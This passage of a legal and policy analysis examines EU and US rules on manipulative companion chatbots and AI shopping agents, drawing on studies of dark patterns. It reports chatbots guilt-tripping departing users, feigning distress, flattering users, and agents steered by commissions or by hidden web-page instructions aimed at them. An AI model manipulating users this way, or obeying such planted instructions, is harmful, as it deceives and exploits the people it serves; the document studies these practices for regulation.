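The simplest solution is to treat the agent as the user's instrument, so that tricking the agent counts as tricking the user. The Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, took a comparable view in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet agent shops on Amazon for its users. It held, on the record before it, that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems (Legal 500, *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents*, 2026). The ruling concerns a computer-misuse statute, so it does not settle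 who is deceived under consumer law.

Experiments show that agents fall for dark patterns. For *SusBench* (2025), Guo and colleagues inserted code into 55 real consumer websites to create nine types of dark pattern, and wrote 313 tasks that would expose an agent to them. They tested five agents that operate websites as a person would, and 29 people, most of whom did not notice that the patterns had been planted. People and agents were both especially susceptible to preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, and resisted tricks that were more obvious. The agents date from 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current agents.

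Because agents resemble people, an authority can judge a page by its effect on people. If the page would mislead the average consumer, it can be unfair whether a person or an agent visits it, and the authority doesn't have to work out how the agent interpreted it. This doesn't work for text that only software reads, such as the hidden instructions that WhatsApp's help pages contained for its own chatbot. A shop could hide a line, invisible to human shoppers, telling visiting agents to choose the most expensive option. Article 5 of the AI Act doesn't cover this either, because it prohibits AI systems that manipulate people, and here an ordinary website manipulates an AI system.

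### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act (DFA) on 11 November 2026. It would move the substance of the UCPD into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add new rules for digital markets. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force.

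Article 10(1) of the DFA proposal prohibits online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording closely follows Article 25 of the DSA but binds every trader with an online interface. The ban would therefore cover Replika, Character.AI and ChatGPT, whether or not they are platforms. A company could still argue that a chatbot's replies are content and not part of its interface. That argument looks weak if the DFA follows the DSA in defining an online interface as any software.

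The proposal would also add ten dark patterns to the list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, bringing it to 62 entries. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, gives examples such as false scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, also lists fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A companion chatbot that keeps pleading after a user has cancelled looks much like the last of these. If it fits the final wording, an authority would no longer have to prove that the pleading affects the average consumer.

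Article 10(3) would let the Commission add dark patterns to the list through a delegated act, without a new law. This matters for chatbots because their techniques may change with each model. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over whether the Commission may extend outright bans this way, because EU law reserves the "essential elements" of legislation for the legislature. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the power but want it to cover updates to the whole list, including its offline practices.

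For companion chatbots, the definition of a transactional decision may matter more than the list. Article 3(3) states that the term includes continuing to use a service, which until now has been stated only in non-binding guidance. An authority could then challenge a chatbot's plea to keep talking even if the user never pays. Article 5(3) also broadens the definition of vulnerability to include a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Bereavement might qualify, but ordinary loneliness might not be grave enough. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the digital rights group EDRi, objects to this limit because loneliness, exhaustion or money worries can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure.

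#### Addictive features

*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that the DFA and the KIDS Act are the first EU proposals to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the DFA covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. A Chinese news report on a leaked draft, 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), described these AI systems as ones that prolong use by simulating a relationship.

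Article 17 mostly requires companies to let users switch these features off, rather than banning them. The Commission considered requiring them to be off by default but rejected this, partly out of concern for business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal finds this hard to accept, since 58% of the consultation respondents who supported EU action wanted such features to be opt-in. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made the choice so tiresome that people blamed the law.

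An off switch suits autoplay better than a companion chatbot. A video service without autoplay still shows videos, but a companion that stops simulating a relationship is no longer the product the user signed up for. The people most attached to the companion are also the least likely to use the switch. A company might argue in its defence that users who left the feature on had chosen it. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text to rule out this defence by making clear that a feature with an off switch can still be unlawful manipulation.

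#### Shopping agents

The DFA deals more firmly with agents that steer their own users. Article 26 covers traders that offer consumers software able to conclude contracts for them. On first use, the consumer must choose between:

- confirming every purchase;
- confirming only some, for example those above a set price;
- letting the agent buy without confirmation.

If the provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, regardless of what the consumer chose. In the kettle example, the agent would have to reveal the commission before buying. Dolejš reports that the law professor Christoph Busch, whose work the Commission cites, sees the disclosure duty as a way to stop agents from becoming "double agents".

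Disclosure may not be enough, because an agent can describe a sponsored kettle truthfully and still make it sound like the only sensible choice. Article 10 might cover such a description if an authority can show that it was likely to manipulate. The proposal is less specific about websites that mislead agents. According to Legal 500, the proposal's recitals state that people keep their consumer rights when they use an agent, even a fully autonomous one. But the test in Article 10 is still whether an interface is likely to deceive "consumers", so the problem of text that only software reads remains.

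Enforcement would also become stronger. For the most widespread infringements, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, the same ceiling as under the DSA.

### The KIDS Act and harm that builds up over time

Most existing bans apply when a practice distorts a decision, such as a purchase or consent to data use. Emotional dependence usually doesn't involve a decision of this kind. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child that it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but over months the child may come to rely on the chatbot at the expense of friends and family. On this view, companion AI needs its own theory of harm, based on the relationship as a whole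 rather than on individual replies.

The KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, comes close to such a rule. Article 14(1)(a) would require providers to avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It would apply to companion chatbots and to general-purpose chatbots that minors can access. Providers would have to assess the risks before launch and monitor them afterwards, although micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring. That exemption is a weakness, since dependence may appear only after months of use.

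Roeingh doubts that providers can tell attachment from dependence. A child who returns to the same companion chatbot for comfort may be fine. The warning signs are that the chatbot acts upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. A provider can test for the first two before launch, but it is much harder to predict whether a child will withdraw from friends, and a design that is harmless for a 17-year-old may harm a 10-year-old.

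Roeingh also points out that Article 14 does not expressly address model training, which can make a chatbot warm and agreeable without anyone designing it as a friend. This gap seems smaller than the first problem because the article covers "system behaviours" as well as design features, so a provider would probably have to correct a clingy chatbot whatever the cause.

The rule on memory is more controversial. By default, Article 14(1)(b) would stop chatbots from using information from a minor's earlier conversations, because memory lets a system accumulate sensitive details and reinforce harmful patterns. But if a teenager mentions suicidal thoughts one evening, a chatbot that can't use that conversation the next day may miss a warning sign. The proposal therefore allows reuse where safety requires it. A provider often can't know in advance which details will matter for safety, so it may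 keep everything. The rule would then depend on the provider using those records only to protect the child.

### State laws on companion chatbots

American states have moved faster, but most of the early laws rely on disclosure. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Operators must also have a protocol for conversations about suicide and, every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An earlier draft would have required steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting, but legislators removed that requirement. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a suicide protocol and reminders that the chatbot is not human. Neither law generally bans manipulative techniques. Washington State's HB 2225 (2026),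 which takes effect in January 2027, does, but only for minors. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", such as feigned distress when a minor wants to end a conversation. Adults in Washington would still have to rely on general consumer law against these techniques.

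## The view that the bans should stay narrow, and the evidence on manipulation

American state legislators introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, fears a patchwork of rules that would burden companies without doing much for children. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and a few targeted safeguards.

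### Flattery and what users want

Some of the bills target sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. Ambrose objects that removing it "nullifies why many users turn to chatbots in the first place", and cites a study in *Science* in which users preferred sycophantic models even when the models gave bad advice. Sycophancy is also hard to define. A New York bill would ban "outputs that prioritize flattery or sycophancy", but a chatbot that says "please" and "thank you" may seem polite to one user and sycophantic to another.

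Ambrose expects vague rules to make companies overcautious. If a company is liable for failing to prevent an undefined "harm" to minors, its safest response is to stop the chatbot from discussing suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. Teenagers who need help with these subjects would lose that chatbot's help. Careless definitions can also cover the wrong products. An early federal bill on AI companions would have applied to Siri and Amazon's Echo, though a July 2026 version puts chatbots into separate tiers.

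The argument about definitions is stronger than the one about preferences, because people can prefer something that is bad for them. The Daily Signal's *Research Sheds Light on the Promise and Peril of AI* (2026) describes what appears to be the same *Science* study. After a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, and more convinced that they were right. Still, the European bans cover deception or distorted decisions, so a ban on flattery as such would go well beyond them.

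Ambrose's report also makes a concession relevant to companion chatbots by criticising a companion that becomes "sad" or "emotionally distant" when a user fails to log in every day. This behaviour resembles the feigned distress that Washington State's new law targets. Ambrose would leave the problem to parental controls, which do not protect lonely adults.

### Free speech and vagueness

In the US, the First Amendment may limit how far any ban can restrict a chatbot's replies. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI output is speech and not conduct, and that protecting it is better than letting the government decide what an AI may say.

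The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, a Character.AI user. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that the defendants compared the service's characters to computer-controlled characters in video games. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, saying she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbots' output was speech. But she also found that the company could invoke its users' right to receive that output, as Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* reports. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis "cursory" on its page about the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

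The case ended before any court could resolve the matter. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The argument has since come up in other cases. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers a dispute over whether OpenAI can use the same defence against a claim that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack.

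AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* points out that most negligence claims would probably fail if courts protect chatbot output as speech. Dark-pattern bans would be less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because the amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. The FTC could still act against a company whose chatbot makes false claims to sell a subscription. A free chatbot's message urging a user to keep talking is a harder case, since it may contain no false statement and offer nothing for sale. However, it would be awkward for a company to defend that message by citing the user's right to receive speech when the user was trying to leave.

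Vagueness has already stopped one dark-pattern ban. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 prohibits businesses from using dark patterns to make children give up personal data or privacy protections unnecessarily, or to lead them into anything the business knows, or has reason to know, is "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. Three Ninth Circuit judges upheld a preliminary injunction against the clause in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* on 12 March 2026. They objected that the harm could be anything from financial exploitation to "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings". The clause also refers to a single child, so a company with millions of young users might be liable for one child's reaction.

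The ruling is narrow. The judges said only that the Act doesn't make clear to businesses which harms count. They did not find its definition of a dark pattern, which it borrows from the CCPA, vague. The district court had also thought that the free-speech challenge to the clause would probably fail. In *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity*, the privacy group EPIC argues that California could delete the vague terms and keep the ban, and that newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina already avoid them. The injunction is preliminary, and in March the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) did not yet know whether NetChoice, the trade association that brought the case, would renew its challenge to the rest of the Act.

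A clingy companion chatbot is likely to cause lost sleep and hurt feelings. An American legislature would therefore be safer banning a specific behaviour, such as pleading after a user says goodbye, than banning harm to "well-being".

### Whether anyone can identify manipulation reliably

A ban is easier to defend if people who apply the same written definition reach the same verdict on a reply. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to build a test for language models based on such definitions. They defined six categories of dark pattern, wrote sample prompts to provoke each one, and used language models to generate more, for a total of 660. They put each prompt once to 14 models. Three of those models then marked whether each reply contained the pattern.

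| Category | What the annotators looked for | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% | 52–94% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially a misleading one | 77% | 41–97% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as misinformation | 55% | 15–86% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Implying that the chatbot is a person or has feelings | 35% | 1–76% |
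| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | 1–64% |
| Sycophancy | Dishonestly reinforcing the user's views | 13% | 1–32% |

The prompts were meant to provoke the behaviour, so the overall average of 48% does not show how often chatbots manipulate people in ordinary conversations. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are also a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The annotators were not entirely neutral, as Gemini was more lenient than the other two about brand bias in Google's own models.

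Some of the categories fit the law better than others. A chatbot that writes misinformation on request may do harm, but it hasn't manipulated the user who asked for it. Kran and colleagues leave out nagging and "confirmshaming", which means wording a refusal so that the user feels foolish, as Amazon's decline button did. Regulators have more experience with these tactics than with most of the six categories the test covers. The test also bypasses companies' private instructions to their chatbots, which can change how a product behaves.

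An authority could use a test like this to show that a model tends to produce deceptive replies, such as claims to have feelings, but not to prove that a reply changed anyone's decision or harmed them. Kran and colleagues overstate the evidence of intent when they write that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", since a model could have learned that tendency from its training text. The differences between models are more useful. If one company's model fosters false friendship in 41% of replies and another's does so in 97%, the second company will struggle to argue that the behaviour was unavoidable.

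Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, cast a wider net for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. They collected dark patterns from earlier research, kept those that could apply to chatbots and worked out how each might appear in conversation. This produced 37 patterns in five groups:

- exploiting data and memory, for example through default data sharing or obstacles to deleting an account;
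- misleading users about facts or about the chatbot itself, such as a claim to be a therapist;
- undermining autonomy to increase engagement, for example by prolonging conversations;
- creating false social and emotional connection, for example through simulated vulnerability;
- pressuring users to spend money, for example through teasers or hidden advertising.

Regulators can use the taxonomy to name techniques they might otherwise overlook, but it doesn't measure how common those techniques are. Joshi and colleagues also use a broader definition than the law. They note that legal definitions focus on practices that get people to give up money, data or something else of value, while design researchers also count psychological harm that builds up gradually. A pattern's inclusion in the taxonomy is therefore not evidence of deception, distortion or harm in a particular case. Joshi and colleagues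 add that some users may welcome certain features, such as simulated emotion, which they recommend making opt-in. This partly accommodates Ambrose's point about preferences.

There is better evidence that people can agree on whether a chatbot's message contains a dark pattern. For an experiment on warnings, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (*AI Watchdog*, 2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, insert dark patterns at fixed points in conversations. Two of the researchers then read 150 of its messages without knowing which were supposed to be manipulative. They agreed on whether a dark pattern was present in 91% of the messages. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement.

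That is good agreement, but the readers knew the subject well and the patterns were fairly blatant. One pattern required the chatbot to claim a lived memory, such as the smell of bread. The automated detector did worse. It disagreed with the script on about a fifth of messages, more often through false alarms than missed patterns, so an authority couldn't rely on such software alone.

### Whether manipulative replies change behaviour

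The most relevant evidence on companion chatbots concerns how they reply when a user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) analysed 1,200 farewells on the six most-downloaded companion apps. The first version of the paper reported that 43% of the replies used one of six manipulative tactics, while a later summary puts the share at over one-third. The tactics include telling users that they are leaving too soon, hinting at something they will miss, implying that the chatbot suffers when they go, and writing as if it were physically holding them back.

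De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics in four preregistered experiments. According to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), the manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye up to 14-fold and worked on members of the general public after only five minutes of chat. Participants stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, which undercuts the idea that such replies merely give users the warmth they want.

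The 14-fold figure is the largest increase, not the typical one. People who have said goodbye normally write little more, so a few extra messages can multiply the total, and some of those messages may have been angry protests. The experiments also provide little evidence about people who have talked to the same companion for months, who may be more susceptible to pressure or may have learned to ignore it.

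This is the strongest evidence so far that manipulative replies distort a choice, because the experiments compared similar people who received different replies. It would help an authority most where the law treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, as the DFA would. It falls far short of proving significant harm under the AI Act. Participants reported anger and guilt and chatted for a few more minutes, but the experiments did not show dependence or lost sleep.

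Five of the six apps used the tactics. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, showed no manipulation, according to The Star's *Harvard researchers just documented how AI emotionally manipulates people* (2025). The study doesn't show what the companies intended, but a company that has read these results and changes nothing will find it hard to claim that it didn't know about the problem or couldn't avoid it.

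Supporters of narrow bans can also point to the final experiment, in which manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app and to speak badly of it. This gives companies a commercial reason to stop using them. But companies see the extra engagement immediately, and the later loss of customers is harder to trace to a particular reply.

### Whether users notice

The case for a ban would be weaker if users could easily recognise manipulation and protect themselves. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral reply. Participants readily spotted false authority, commercial bias and intrusive questions, but they often missed flattery and excessive politeness or took them for normal service, especially when concentrating on a task. Most resisted the manipulation they recognised, but a smaller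 group accepted or even preferred it because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining.

That last finding gives Ambrose some support. However, the study is small, and real users never see a neutral reply next to the manipulative one, so they probably notice less than the participants did. An authority could cite the study to argue that an average consumer would miss certain kinds of deception, but not to show distorted behaviour or harm, because participants only judged prepared exchanges. The study doesn't help show developers' intent either, because Shi and colleagues deliberately left it out of their definition.

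Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked 150 American adults to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use ten dark patterns. Participants could flag any suspicious message, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. Without warnings, participants followed 71.7% of the suggestions the chatbot steered them toward. The figure fell to 53.7% in a group that saw a dismissible warning whenever a detector found a dark pattern. A warning that required a written response had no statistically significant effect.

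At one point the chatbot praised a hotel that had lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative. Half of the participants without warnings chose it, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissable warning. Yet the warned group did not flag significantly more messages. Some people may have noticed the manipulation without reporting it, or the warning may have made them more cautious even if they didn't identify the trick.

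Every group in the experiment received manipulative suggestions, so we don't know how often people would have followed honest ones. The experiment measures the effect of a warning, which could also put people off good advice. The hotel choice is the best evidence of distortion, since participants could have checked the ratings and prices. Nobody had to pay for the hotel, so the experiment can't establish financial harm. It also can't show what any company intended, because the researchers wrote the manipulation.

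These results also cast doubt on disclosure as a remedy. Ambrose wants chatbots to label sponsored content, and the DFA would make shopping agents reveal commissions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an earlier shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four participants noticed that a chatbot was steering them. "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the effect of the steering.

### Proving what a chatbot did

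A chatbot's replies vary with the user, the conversation and chance, and Joshi and colleagues warn that their examples may not be reproducible. If an authority records a guilt-tripping reply in March and the company replaces the model in June, the reply is still a breach, but nobody can repeat the test unless the company has kept the old model.

Testing works well for detecting common manipulation. Suppose a chatbot responds manipulatively to 37% of farewells. If an authority says goodbye in 20 separate conversations, the chance of seeing no manipulation is about 1 in 10,000. If the chatbot responds manipulatively to only 1% of farewells, even 100 attempts have a 37% chance of finding nothing. A new test account also has no history of private disclosures, so it may miss the manipulation that a lonely long-term user receives.

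Conversation logs can fill that gap by showing what real users were told and whether they kept talking. But the company holds the logs, and they contain intimate details that an authority would have to protect. Logs also don't show what a user would have done after a neutral reply, so an authority also needs a comparison with neutral replies.

The company may already have compared versions of its chatbot, since online services often test different versions of a product on randomly chosen users. If an internal test showed that a clingier version kept subscribers longer, and the company released it for that reason, the records would be evidence of both distortion and intent. An authority would still need separate proof of harm, such as complaints or data on overnight use and spending. In its 2025 orders to companion chatbot companies, the FTC asked about some of this. To connect the answers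 to a particular conversation, an authority would also need to know which model version and instructions were in use that day.
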